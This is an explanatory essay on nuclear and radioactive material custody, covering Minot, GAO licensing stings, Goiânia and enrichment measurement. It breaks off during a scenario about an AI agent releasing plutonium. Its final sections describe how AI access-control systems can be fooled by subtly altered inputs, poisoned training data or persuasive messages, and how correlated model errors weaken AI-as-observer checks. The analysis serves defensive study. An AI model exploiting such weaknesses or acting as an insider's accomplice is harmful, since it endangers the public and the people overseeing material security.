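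Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the senators that the weapons were always in the hands of American airmen. Levin objected that the pilots did not know they had them. Custody includes knowing what one has and where it is, and in that sense the Air Force had lost custody of six warheads that its own aircraft was carrying.

### Why the checks failed together

Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's first investigation, said that about 10 people had broken handling procedures and another 10 to 15 were involved in the scheduling errors. That many people are unlikely to have failed on the same job by coincidence.

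Suppose four crews each have a 90% chance of noticing a wrong payload. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. Now suppose that on one job in 100, a shared belief that the missiles are unarmed leads all four to skip the check. The overall chance of a miss rises to about one in 100, and adding a fifth crew with the same belief would barely reduce it.

At Minot, each crew's inaction gave the next crew a reason to be less careful. A convoy crew that sees a pylon leave the store is likely to assume that the breakout crew has looked at it, and a pilot who finds it under the wing can assume that everyone has. The Defense Science Board accepts that this belief may explain the skipped checks, but it also found a more basic confusion. The checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", and some did not think this required a physical check, so four verifications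 could all consist of reading the same document.

The paperwork was weak. According to Spencer and colleagues, airmen relied on a PowerPoint slide from one inexperienced coworker instead of the published maintenance schedule, which they avoided because it was complicated and might raise classification problems.

The two crews used to compare serial numbers and sign for the weapons at every handover, which made it harder for one crew to pass an unchecked assumption to the next. The Air Force still did this for the warheads of intercontinental missiles but had dropped it for bomber weapons, reasoning that they moved only within the base. The pylon's build-up sheet listed missiles and warheads by serial number, so a crew that compared the sheet with the pylon would have had a good chance of finding the mistake. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signatures and storing armed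 and unarmed missiles separately.

Other checks had disappeared gradually. The breakout crew's first verification should take about 45 minutes, and crews had begun hitching up the trailer at the same time to save time. The loading crew's checklist had once included a check of each missile's safety status, but someone removed that step in the decade before the flight. Spencer and colleagues found no indication of whether headquarters knew about the change.

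Inspectors missed the decline. They usually gave Minot good reports, and they announced some visits as much as 18 months ahead, which let commanders choose their best people for the day. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review* (2008) concluded that its nuclear surety (the safety, security and reliability of the weapons) was "sound, but needs strengthening". That was generous, given that about 25 people had just failed together. About three and a half years after the flight, the board reviewed the Air Force again. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that it found progress and some serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

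### A wrong record and a direct measurement

If each crew had scanned a barcode on the pylon, a computer checking the number against the movement plan would have caught the mistake at the first scan. It could have stopped the tow without depending on the deputy maintenance chief to speak up. A computer using the internal work documents would have approved the pylon at every scan, because no one had updated those documents to remove it.

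A second Air Force mistake shows how far an error in a record can spread. In March 2005, F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming received ten forward sections of re-entry vehicles, classified parts that fit on the front of intercontinental missiles. A computer had ordered them automatically to even out stocks between bases. Four days later, an item manager with three months' experience decided the base had too many and had four sent to a warehouse in Utah.

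The sender did not mark the containers properly, and the warehouse staff did not open them. Spencer and colleagues report that when the barcode failed to scan, the staff arbitrarily chose a stock number, which belonged to a helicopter battery. In 2006 the warehouse shipped the parts to Taiwan, which had ordered 135 such batteries. Taiwan noticed the error in January 2007, but the US government acknowledged it only after 14 months and repeated requests.

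The scanner's failure showed that the record was incomplete, but the staff removed this warning by inventing an entry. After that, the label matched the stock list. Opening one container would have exposed the error, as would weighing it if the battery's weight was on file and differed enough.

A radiation detector can likewise check whether an object matches its label. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector at the exit from Minot's weapons store could probably have shown that a supposedly inert pylon contained nuclear material, whichever list the crews were using. A yes-or-no result would have been enough, and would have avoided displaying a detailed measurement that could reveal secrets about a warhead's design.

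But the crews could already check the payload by looking through a window, which is at least as easy as using a hand-held detector. They didn't look because they thought they knew what the payload was, and they might have skipped a detector check for the same reason. A fixed detector would do better because it would measure every trailer regardless of what the driver believed, and an interlock could keep the gate shut until the reading matched the declared payload. Someone would still have to take an alarm seriously, which was the weak point at Y-12.

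### How gamma rays identify a material

Many radioactive nuclei emit gamma rays, a penetrating kind of radiation, as they decay. Each isotope emits them at particular energies, measured in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Caesium-137 produces strong gamma rays at 662 keV, and cobalt-60 produces them at 1,173 and 1,332 keV. For uranium-235, inspectors mainly use the gamma rays at 186 keV.

A gamma ray that deposits energy in a detector produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on that energy. A computer sorts the pulses by size and plots how many fall in each energy range. On this graph, called a spectrum, each line appears as a peak. Some gamma rays deposit only part of their energy, which creates a broad background that the analyst has to subtract before comparing the peaks with a library of known lines. Fedon, Mourikis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accurate Radioisotope Identification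 in Mixed Materials Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that this work has traditionally relied on experts who recognise isotopes from experience.

To find the enrichment, the analyst needs to compare uranium-235 with uranium-238. A gram of pure uranium-235 emits roughly 45,000 gamma rays a second at 186 keV. Uranium-238 has a more convenient line at 1,001 keV, which comes from one of its decay products. In material old enough for that product to have built up, a gram of uranium-238 gives about 100 of these gamma rays a second. If e is the enrichment, written as a fraction, the ratio R of the two emission rates is

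R = 450 × e / (1 − e), so e = R / (R + 450)

A ratio of 50 therefore means an enrichment of 50/500, or 10%. The ratio rises steeply with enrichment:

| Enrichment | 186 keV gamma rays per second, from 1 g of uranium | 1,001 keV gamma rays per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 315 | 99 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 2,250 | 95 | 24 |
| 20% | 9,000 | 80 | 113 |
| 90% | 40,500 | 10 | 4,050 |

These are the rates at which the material emits gamma rays. The detector will record different rates because uranium and the walls of its container absorb more of the lower-energy gamma rays, and because detectors respond differently at different energies. Analysts correct for these effects or calibrate the instrument with samples of known enrichment. Established programs automate much of this analysis. *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra*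 (2023) cites several, including MGAU for uranium and FRAM for plutonium, so automated analysis of spectra predates the current interest in machine learning.

Random variation also limits the accuracy. A peak of N counts has a statistical uncertainty of about √N, so 10,000 counts are uncertain by 100, or 1%. At an enrichment of 20%, an error of 1% is 0.2 percentage points, enough to put a store in the wrong security category. Measuring for four times as long halves the statistical uncertainty but does not reduce the error from a wrong correction for the container.

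Machine learning can improve this kind of measurement without replacing it. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California used it to find the parts of a detector where an unwanted signal at 195 keV interfered most with the 186 keV peak. Excluding those parts from the analysis reduced the systematic error in fitting the peak by a factor of about three. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025), from the same laboratory, reports that such methods reduced uncertainty by about 20% on six detectors. The IAEA is adopting this type of detector as its main field instrument for measuring enrichment. The improvement is modest, but it was achieved on physical instruments, and an inspector can still examine the peak used to calculate the result.

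### Perfect scores and real cargo

In 2026, researchers at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates reported models that used simulated spectra to classify uranium as natural, low-enriched or highly enriched with 100% accuracy. The result shows that the simulated spectra contained enough information to separate the three classes.

How impressive that is depends on the samples. Natural uranium and uranium at 90% differ more than a thousandfold in the ratio above, so a simple threshold could separate them. Telling 19% from 21% is much harder, because the ratio changes only from about 106 to 120. The simulations also have to include the complications found in real measurements. If the same physical model generates both the training and the test spectra, both omit the same effects, and those omissions can't be detected from the score, even a perfect one.

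*The Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Isotope Identification*, by Fjeldsted, Morrow and colleagues, compares four kinds of classifier on test data that differed from the training data. They tested this way because synthetic spectra may not have quite the same shape as measured ones, and real measurements are too expensive to cover every arrangement. An isotope's spectrum looks different when the source is in another container or at another distance from the detector. If a developer reports accuracy only on familiar arrangements, customs officers don't learn how well the classifier handles unfamiliar ones, which is what they most need to know.

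Abdolpour, Masoudi and Fathi (2026), in *Comparison of nonlinear autoencoder and linear PCA dimensionality reduction*, trained an autoencoder and principal component analysis on simulated spectra from a common type of detector and tested them on real spectra. Both methods were nearly perfect under ideal conditions. The autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each spectrum and learns to reconstruct it, performed better when the detector's energy scale drifted by up to 20% in either direction. Drift in that range could make a line at 186 keV appear anywhere from about 149 to 223 keV.

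Trained models have also estimated the enrichment of real uranium samples with an average error of about 0.1 percentage points. That would be accurate enough to easily distinguish power-reactor fuel from weapon-grade uranium, but not always to tell whether a sample is above or below 20% enrichment. A few errors could also be much larger than the average.

The United States tried to automate identification at its borders well before these studies. The monitors at its ports could detect radiation but not identify its source. Ceramic tiles, cat litter and other harmless goods contain natural radioactivity, so officers had to pull many lorries aside and check them with hand-held instruments. The Department of Homeland Security planned to buy Advanced Spectroscopic Portals, which were meant to identify the isotope as a lorry drove through and clear harmless loads automatically.

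The early tests overstated how well the new portals worked. In 2007, congressional auditors found that the department had done trial runs with almost all the materials it would use in the formal tests, and had let the manufacturers adjust their systems using the results. This is close to training a classifier on its test data. In later tests, the portals outperformed the existing monitors under some conditions and did about as well under others. During field trials in 2009, they also raised more false alarms for nuclear material than expected, and officers have to take these more seriously than alarms for naturally radioactive goods such as cat litter.

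The department cancelled the programme in 2011. Detectors and software have both improved since then, and automatic identification may yet prove possible, but the failure shows why a port should want test results from ordinary cargo, with materials the developers have not practised on. At a port with a million lorries a year, even one false identification in a thousand would mean 1,000 serious alarms a year.

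### What a correct identification leaves open

At Minot, the crews knew why they were moving the missiles but were wrong about what was inside them. An inspector can also identify uranium correctly without knowing what it is for. If a detector correctly identifies 10 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, the material could be intended for a reactor or a weapon. Some research reactors have used fuel at about that enrichment, and American naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium. A more accurate detector would measure the enrichment better but provide no further evidence of the purpose.

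The same is true earlier in production, when the uranium is still uranium hexafluoride gas. EIN Presswire's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* describes an instrument that measures the gas through a pipe wall in an enrichment plant. The IAEA installed the first one, the Online Enrichment Monitor, at Natanz in Iran in 2016. Uranium gradually builds up inside the pipe and emits the same gamma rays as the gas, so analysts have to estimate the deposit's contribution and subtract it.

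A newer prototype from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory separates the two signals with an array of detectors behind two kinds of collimator, a shield that restricts what a detector can see. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one group of detectors registers the full signal from both gas and deposit, while the other registers 60% of the gas signal and 20% of the deposit signal. If the first group records 1,000 counts and the second 520, then

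gas + deposit = 1,000
0.6 × gas + 0.2 × deposit = 520

The gas accounts for 800 counts and the deposit for 200. Without the second equation, an analyst might attribute all 1,000 counts to the gas. This would overestimate the gas signal by 25% and, at constant gas pressure, could lead the analyst to mistake an enrichment of 4% for 5%.

The improved monitor could therefore prevent a false accusation against a plant that had declared a 4% limit, or reveal sooner that a plant had exceeded it. It could not show what the plant's owners planned to do with the uranium.

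The material's form narrows the possibilities a little. Many research reactors use thin plates of uranium combined with aluminium, so a shipment of finished plates is more consistent with a reactor than bare metal would be. A buyer could still dissolve the plates and recover the uranium. To rule that out, an inspector would have to find out whether the reactor exists, how much fuel it uses and whether the plates reached it.

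## Radioactive sources: a false purpose and a source taken for scrap

When a company asks for a radioactive source to use on building sites, someone has to check that it does construction work, just as an inspector has to check that a fuel buyer's reactor exists. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested such checks three times. Its investigators invented companies and tried to obtain radioactive material, and each time at least one attempt succeeded.

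Sources are harder to supervise than plutonium because so many ordinary organisations own them. The NRC counts about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material in American medicine, industry and research. These are the top two of the five categories the IAEA uses to rank sources by the harm they can do. Category 3 begins at the amount that could permanently injure someone. In 40 "agreement states" the state government issues most of the licences, and the NRC issues the rest.

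### Three tests of licensing

| Report | What the investigators did | Result | What GAO recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Applied for two licences for companies without premises | The NRC granted one by post; the investigators withdrew the other when a state examiner announced a visit | Better screening, regular reviews of examiners' work, and ways to prevent counterfeiting |
| 2016 | Applied for three licences for companies with empty rented premises | Regulators visited all three, refused two and licensed one | Tracking of category 3 sources and licences, checks by sellers with the regulator, and possible security reviews on site |
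| 2022 | Tried to buy category 3 quantities with forged licences | Two American sellers shipped the material; a foreign seller checked with the state, which ended that attempt | An immediate duty on sellers to check category 3 licences, and licences that are harder to forge |

According to GAO's 2007 testimony, the NRC's examiner telephoned the investigators and asked them to certify that their machines would return to the company's office between construction jobs. The company had no office and no construction jobs, but the investigators certified it anyway, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. The NRC had recently given its examiners 12 screening checks, such as searching the internet for the company, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

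The NRC suspended this kind of licensing while it decided what to change. In 2008 it dropped its "good faith presumption", the policy of assuming applicants were honest, and told its staff to visit every applicant they did not know.

In the 2016 test, GAO's investigators left their rented premises empty so that they would fail such a visit. One regulator asked for business documents they could not produce, and it could not confirm the work history of their radiation safety officer. Another refused a licence until the site had a safe storage container and looked like a working business. The third accepted the company's promises to build its facilities and hire staff later, and the regulator's official handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

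That third regulator used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and the NRC had rated its performance satisfactory in every area. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under extra NRC supervision because of staffing problems. A detailed form evidently does little good if nobody checks the answers. Three visits are too few to estimate how often officials make this mistake, since the 95% confidence interval for one failure in three runs from about 1% to 91%.

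In both of these tests, the investigators also altered the licence they had obtained, and suppliers agreed to sell them more than the regulator had approved. The 2022 test focused on the sellers. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators paid for two shipments and refused them on delivery, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers. Two such purchases together could have added up to a category 2 quantity.

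The foreign seller asked the state whether the licence was genuine, and the state alerted the FBI. No American rule required the seller to ask, and it lost a sale by doing so.

A seller is not supposed to need to investigate a licensed buyer, because the regulator has already done so. The system fails if the regulator accepts the applicant's account of its business and the seller then accepts the applicant's copy of the licence, because both are relying on evidence from the applicant they are meant to check. The crews at Minot relied on one another in a similar way, but nobody was trying to deceive them.

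### What a database can check

| Remedy | Who or what can do it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit before licensing | A person | A company without the staff, equipment or work it describes | A false purpose, if the visitor accepts promises |
| Checking a licence with its issuer | A person by telephone, or a database | A forged or altered licence | A genuine licence granted for a false purpose |
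| Security features on the licence | A scanner and a database | The same | The same |
| Tracking sources | A database that relies on holders' reports | A licensee with more material than its licence allows | Transfers that nobody reports |

A database works very well for confirming that a licence exists and what it permits. Sellers of category 1 and 2 sources must already check this with the regulator or through the NRC's License Verification System, which combines a database of licences with the National Source Tracking System. The tracking system records the manufacture, shipment, arrival and disposal of each source. Holders must report each transaction by the end of the next business day.

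Even for these categories, the check is only partly automatic. If a buyer already holds more than its licence allows, the system refers the seller to the regulator. NRC officials told GAO in 2016 that licences were too complex for full automation to be practical, because a program would have to calculate how much more each licensee could acquire. Software has since become much better at reading complicated documents, so this objection may be weaker now.

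Electronic verification would have stopped the 2022 purchases, because no regulator had issued the licences. It would also have exposed the alterations in the 2007 and 2016 tests. But any seller who checked the original licences from those two tests would have found them valid, because the regulator had issued them by mistake.

A program could also do some of the screening before a licence is granted, such as checking a company's registration or comparing its application with earlier ones. But the best evidence against the companies in 2016 was an empty room, which someone had to visit to see. A video call might replace some visits, although the applicant would control what the camera showed.

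### The NRC's reply and the unfinished rules

The NRC (2007) responded to the first test by saying that new applicants would now get a visit or have to come in and prove their good faith. It also called the risk small, saying that a dirty bomb (explosives that scatter radioactive material) made from those devices would give people a dose comparable to a CAT scan. After the 2016 test, it trained its own staff and the states' staff to make visits, but maintained in its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* that its licensing rules were still adequate for the risks.

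In 2019 the NRC revised its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, as well as questions about their security. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation on site reviews.

The NRC has made less progress on checks by sellers. It agreed in 2022 that sellers should have to verify category 3 licences, but declined to order them to do so at once. Its staff drafted a rule instead. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two over whether to propose it, which ended the work. The commission had also split two to two in 2009, over tracking category 3 sources.

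The disagreement is partly about which harms to count. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) criticises the NRC for considering early deaths and direct injuries from radiation but leaving out the costs of evacuation, cleanup and lost business. In 2019 a contractor accidentally breached a caesium-137 source at a University of Washington medical building in Seattle. About 1.25 curies leaked, less than a category 3 quantity. The building stayed closed until April 2021, and the accident cost $156 million.

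NRC staff estimated that tracking category 3 sources and licences would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, or $28 million over ten years, in 2023 dollars. Sandia National Laboratories estimated the damage from a dirty bomb with a category 1 or category 3 quantity at $24 billion to $30 billion. At the lower figure, tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an attack over the decade by about one in 860. The NRC considers an attack unlikely, and nobody can measure such a small change in its probability. But if the NRC excludes economic damage from the calculation, tracking will look like a poor investment almost regardless of the probability.

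GAO's status page lists both of its 2022 recommendations as open and records no further action on category 3 verification as of March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on QR codes and similar security features for licences. It planned to resume testing between July and September 2026 and to finish by the end of March 2027.

A separate proposal, reported in American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026), would create a new class of "standard general licenses" and could change who needs individual approval. Under the existing general licences, companies can own devices with small sources, such as luminous exit signs, without applying to a regulator. If the new class worked the same way for stronger sources, there would be no application to prompt a visit, so the effect depends heavily on which sources it covers. The NRC plans to publish the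 final rule on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so in December 2026 a seller of category 3 material may still rely on a copy of the buyer's licence.

### Goiânia, 1987

A source with a genuine declared purpose can also become dangerous once that purpose ends. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988) describes a case in central Brazil. A private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises at the end of 1985, taking one treatment machine and leaving behind another, which contained caesium-137. The clinic did not inform the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. Others later demolished part of the building, which left the machine unsecured.

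In September 1987 two men entered the ruin and took the part of the machine that held the source, thinking the metal might be worth something. They broke the capsule while trying to take the assembly apart at home, then sold the pieces to a scrap dealer. The caesium was in a soluble salt that spread easily and glowed blue in the dark. The glow fascinated the dealer, who showed the salt to friends and relatives, and some of them took fragments home.

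People fell ill within days, but doctors did not at first suspect radiation. The dealer's wife connected the illnesses with the glowing material and had what was left of it taken to the public health office. A physicist borrowed a radiation detector to examine it. While he was on his way there, the needle went to the top of the scale whichever way he pointed the detector, so he assumed it was broken and fetched another, which gave the same reading. By then, more than two weeks had passed since the theft.

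Four people died. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them.

The clinic could have prevented the accident by reporting the machine, the authority by asking what had happened to it, and whoever took over the site by having it removed. Each may have thought the machine was somebody else's responsibility. The scrap dealer and the two men who sold him the metal had the least chance of recognising the danger, and they and their families suffered most.

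A tracking database would not necessarily have raised an alarm. For nearly two years, an entry placing the source at the old clinic would have been correct, even though the source was no longer used in radiotherapy and no staff were there to look after it. A program could detect that a clinic had stopped sending reports or had registered a new address, and alert the regulator. Someone would then have had to visit the building, find the machine and make somebody responsible for it.

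### Activity and use

The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) ranks a source by dividing its activity by a danger value, D. Activity is the number of atomic nuclei that decay each second, and one terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays a second. D is the activity at which a particular substance could kill or permanently injure someone if nobody controls it. The guide also assigns categories to common uses.

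| Category | Activity divided by D | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Radiotherapy machines, large irradiators for sterilising goods |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Industrial radiography, which looks for flaws in metal |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Gauges for surveying oil wells, stronger industrial gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Weaker industrial gauges |
| 5 | Under 0.01 | Some small medical implants |

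The source at Goiânia had an activity of 50.9 TBq, and D for caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq:

50.9 / 0.1 = 509

That puts it in category 2 by activity, although radiotherapy machines belong in category 1 by use. Most machines of this type contain cobalt-60, which has a lower danger value of 0.03 TBq. A 150 TBq cobalt source has a ratio of 5,000, so it is in category 1 by both activity and use.

When the two methods disagree, the IAEA's guide generally follows the use, so the Goiânia machine would be in category 1. The guide suggests relying on the ratio alone when, for example, the use is unknown or not on its list, or several sources have been gathered together. The American rules in 10 CFR Part 37 go by activity. Their thresholds for caesium-137 are 100 TBq for category 1 and 1 TBq for category 2, so the same machine would be in category 2.

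Both approaches have advantages. When sources are classified by use, a hospital does not have to recalculate the category as its source decays, and the IAEA can take account of experience with similar machines. As with the grading of plutonium and uranium, classifying by activity prevents an owner from getting lighter duties by describing the use differently. The category also still applies after the source is no longer used. Caesium-137 loses half its activity in about 30 years, so a 50.9 TBq source would take about 170 years to fall below category 2, which is longer than most clinics stay open.

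Neither approach measures the cost of cleaning up. The Seattle leak amounted to about 0.046 TBq, a ratio of 0.46, which is category 4.

### Watching a source by alarm or by eye

Part 37 covers category 1 and 2 radioactive material. Owners must check the background of anyone with unescorted access, keep the material in a security zone, detect and assess any unauthorised entry, and call the police if someone may be stealing it. They do not need armed guards of their own. The IAEA's *Security of Radioactive Sources* (2009), which the agency has since revised, gives similar advice to governments. Both documents allow either electronic detection or human observation for much of the work.

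| Duty | Part 37 | IAEA guide of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect entry to the secured area | Alarms, monitored video or direct observation by a person | Electronic sensors or continuous surveillance by staff |
| Detect removal of a category 1 source | Immediately, by sensors with an alarm, monitored video or direct observation | Immediately, by electronic tamper detection or continuous surveillance by staff |
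| Confirm that a source is still there | Weekly for category 2, by physical checks, tamper-indicating devices, use of the source or other means | Daily for category 1, weekly for category 2, monthly for category 3 |

A hospital can therefore rely on staff in the treatment room during the day and an alarm at night. The American rules require a large plutonium store to have armed guards at the entrance as well as alarms. The lighter rules for radioactive sources are reasonable, since a hospital cannot run like a weapons plant, but they depend more on the equipment working and on someone responding to it.

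In April 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the weekly check for category 2 sources. It argues that companies handle many of these sources every day and would soon notice if one was missing. The proposal would also remove the separate duty to maintain and test alarms, on the grounds that normal use exposes any faults. Owners would have to contact the local police about their security plans at least every three years instead of every year, and would no longer have to repeat background checks every ten years. The NRC says that since 2013 no repeat check has led an owner to withdraw anyone's access.

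The argument about daily use is convincing for a radiography camera that a crew takes out every morning, but much weaker for a source left unused in a locked room since the clinic bought a newer machine. Nobody would notice if that source disappeared, or open the door often enough to discover a failed sensor. Even Y-12, with guards on duty all night, had a faulty security device that nobody had noticed.

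The choice of category affects the Goiânia machine too. Under the IAEA's 2009 guide, someone would check a category 1 source every day. Part 37 would require a weekly check, and the NRC's proposal would set no fixed interval. Owners would still have to detect intruders, but only an owner who still looked after the building would do so. The NRC could keep the weekly check for sources out of use and drop it for those in daily use, which would save most of the work it objects to.

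The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for this final rule as well, so the existing duties should still apply in December 2026. For disused sources, GAO has recommended that the NRC assess other measures, including time limits on keeping them, fees, and money set aside in advance for disposal. A time limit could have helped at Goiânia if the authority had sent someone to the clinic when the limit expired.

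## AI with authority over access and material

Most of the software described so far gives information to a person who then decides, such as an inspector reviewing images or a seller checking a licence. Some proposals would let the AI itself open a door or release a container.

### Doors, scanners and patrols

Baweja and colleagues' report on insider threats describes three systems that could operate at a nuclear site with "limited human intervention in the immediate decision loop". One recognises faces and unlocks restricted areas. Another examines X-ray images at a checkpoint and decides whether each item may pass. The third is a ground vehicle or drone that patrols alone and reports anything unusual.

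Face recognition, AI screening and security robots are not equally mature. Companies already sell face recognition for doors, and the US Transportation Security Administration is exploring AI for screening luggage. New York tried an autonomous security robot in its subway and ended the trial in 2024.

Face recognition protects a door better when it compares each person with the photograph linked to their badge than when it searches the photographs of all authorised staff. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people one time in 10,000. A stranger with a stolen badge would have a one in 10,000 chance of getting in. If the program instead searched the photographs of 500 staff, the stranger's chance would be about one in 20. Neither method would have stopped Smirnov at Luch, because he worked there.

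Baweja and colleagues ask operators to supervise such systems continuously, be able to intervene immediately, and test them without warning. They also ask operators to have another way to check identity when the system fails, hire outsiders to look for weaknesses, keep logs that let someone reconstruct each decision, and suspend any system that works less well for some groups of people. Patrol vehicles need collision avoidance and an emergency stop.

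The report nevertheless concludes that all AI used against insider threats should remain decision support and should not "replace human judgment", which is hard to reconcile with a door that opens automatically. A supervisor who reads the log at the end of a shift learns of a wrong entry hours after it happened. That delay may be acceptable at an outer gate, where other barriers remain. At a vault, a person would need to approve the entry before the door opened.

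Baweja and colleagues also rule out using AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because known cases are so rare. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a thief and a program correctly classifies 99% of thieves and 99% of honest employees. In a workforce of 10,000, it would flag about 100 honest employees and probably the thief. If the program only sent names to an investigator, the errors would waste time and lose some goodwill. If it could cancel badges, about 100 innocent people would lose access to their work.

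Practitioners seem to share this caution. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, surveyed 15 experts from US national laboratories, who wanted AI to inform people rather than run operations autonomously. One saw "no clear use case" for large language models yet. The survey is small and records opinions rather than how well AI performs. The paper proposes gathering better evidence at a shared test site, where operators and regulators could try out cameras, video analysis and access control.

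### The case for more authority

Software can monitor every camera continuously, all night. This could be useful, since an officer at Y-12 overlooked two intruders who were visible on screen. It would not have made up for the site's broken fixed camera.

A program also has no debts and no family for a gang to hold hostage, as robbers held the families of two Northern Bank keyholders, but the people who maintain it may have both. In the hypothetical workforce used earlier, one employee in 1,000 is a thief and one colleague in 20 would help, a risk of one in 20,000. If a program replaces the colleague, any one of ten administrators might be able to alter it. If each would agree to help one time in 20, the chance that at least one would is about 40%, and the risk rises to about one in 2,500. That figure overstates the risk in practice, because each administrator who refused might report the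 thief. The operator would still be wise to apply the two-person rule to the software by requiring two administrators for every change.

Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a comparison of human and AI insiders, that language models with extra training in following instructions tend to be easier to manipulate. A well-written message might turn such a model into an accomplice, though a bribe would not.

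The operator must decide whether to let a manager overrule the program. A gang could threaten a manager who has that power, but if nobody has it, staff can't correct the program when it makes a mistake in an emergency.

Automation can also reduce radiation doses without giving a program authority over access or material. In the Oak Ridge vault study, remote handling cut the drivers' dose while people in a control centre still released every can.

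An ordinary interlock has most of these advantages too. A lock that needs two codes, for example, is not subject to fatigue or bribery. Unlike the lock, an AI can interpret a face, a document or an explanation, and an attacker can exploit that ability by supplying a misleading one.

### The case against

Lackner and Zarka (2026), in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, describe two ways to mislead an AI system. An attacker can alter its inputs too slightly for operators to notice, or corrupt its training data. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that a small, constant amount of corrupted data can influence a model. Adding more good data may therefore not reduce the effect.

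False inputs fool people too, as when two American sellers accepted the forged licences in GAO's 2022 test. But a trick that fools a program may work at every site running the same version, whereas a second guard may catch what the first one missed.

Opacity is a more complicated objection. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security*, a 2023 article for the IAEA, Hewes quotes Scott Purvis, an agency official, who considers it impractical to trust models that replace direct measurements unless people already understand how the algorithms reach decisions. Martin and Mercer reply, in effect, that people are opaque too, since someone's explanation of a decision may not reflect how they made it. An operator can partly avoid the problem by requiring the decision to rest on evidence that others can check without understanding the model, such as a serial number,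 a weight and a signed order.

Hewes also wrote that using AI to replace a human was "not feasible". AI has improved so much since June 2023 that this judgement needs fresh evidence. His warning about manipulated inputs is less dated, since Lackner and Zarka gave the same warning in 2026.

The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge, but Baweja and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that people rely on AI even when it is wrong. An operator who has approved a program's last 10,000 recommendations without finding an error will probably approve the next one too. Lackner and Zarka add that human approval may not be an adequate control when a decision has to be made within moments.

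Most urgent decisions in custody are decisions to close something. A program could lock a vault within a second of an alarm and leave the later unlocking to a person. Even automatic locking needs limits, because it can trap people in a fire.

Martin and Mercer find no agreement on who should be accountable for an AI's actions. At a licensed plant, however, the company holding the licence has the legal duty to protect the material, whichever tools it uses, so it is clear whom the regulator can penalise. But replacing a guard with an AI removes a deterrent, because a guard who takes a bribe risks prison, while a fine on the company gives the AI no comparable reason to refuse.

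### Can an AI be the second person?

Suppose each of the two observers in a two-person rule misses a wrong act with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The chance that both miss the act is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 5%, the correlation matters enormously:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Chance that the second misses if the first has |
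|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Two copies of one model cannot reliably check each other's work because they have learned the same things from the same data. Given the same camera image, they will usually give the same answer, even when it is wrong. Giving each copy a different camera would help if one view were blocked, but not if neither copy could recognise a type of container.

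Two checkers whose errors are correlated can be worse than a less accurate pair whose errors are nearly independent. If two copies of a model each miss 2% of wrong acts, with a correlation of 0.9, about 1.8% of wrong acts get past both. For two people who each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.1, the figure is about 0.7%. An operator who compared only individual error rates would choose the model, even though the two people together would miss fewer wrong acts.

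Combining a person with a model looks better. If the person misses 5%, the model misses 2% and the correlation is 0.1, the version of the formula for unequal error rates gives a joint miss rate of about 0.4%, which is a good argument for adding an AI observer. The benefit disappears if the person stops looking whenever the model raises no alarm, because the pair then misses the same 2% as the model alone.

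Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's output. This should reduce the correlation between their errors, but it may not bring it close to zero, because different companies may have trained their models on much of the same internet text. The operator can measure the correlation by staging violations and counting how many both models miss. Two models that each miss about 50 of 1,000 staged violations would share two or three of those misses if their errors were independent, and about 26 if the correlation were 0.5.

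The formula describes chance errors, but a thief does not act at random. If a thief finds one action that both models overlook, neither will catch it, whatever the staged tests showed.

An AI could be a third observer without any change to the American rules, which call for two "individuals". Its designers would have to decide what it could do when it saw a violation. A person in the room can ask a colleague what a second container is for, and the answer may clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise set off an alarm.

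### A request for four kilograms

Suppose an AI agent manages a plutonium store and receives a request for 4 kg to make test fuel at a laboratory. The agent can read documents, query databases and unlatch containers. Before releasing the material, it would have to answer at least five questions.

| Question | What the agent could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Badge, face and a call to a number already on file | The employee is genuine but lying, or under threat |
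| What is in the container? | Serial number, seal, weight and a radiation measurement | Someone has tampered with the instruments |
| May the laboratory have it? | The licence, checked with the regulator, and the laboratory's current stock | The regulator granted the licence by mistake |
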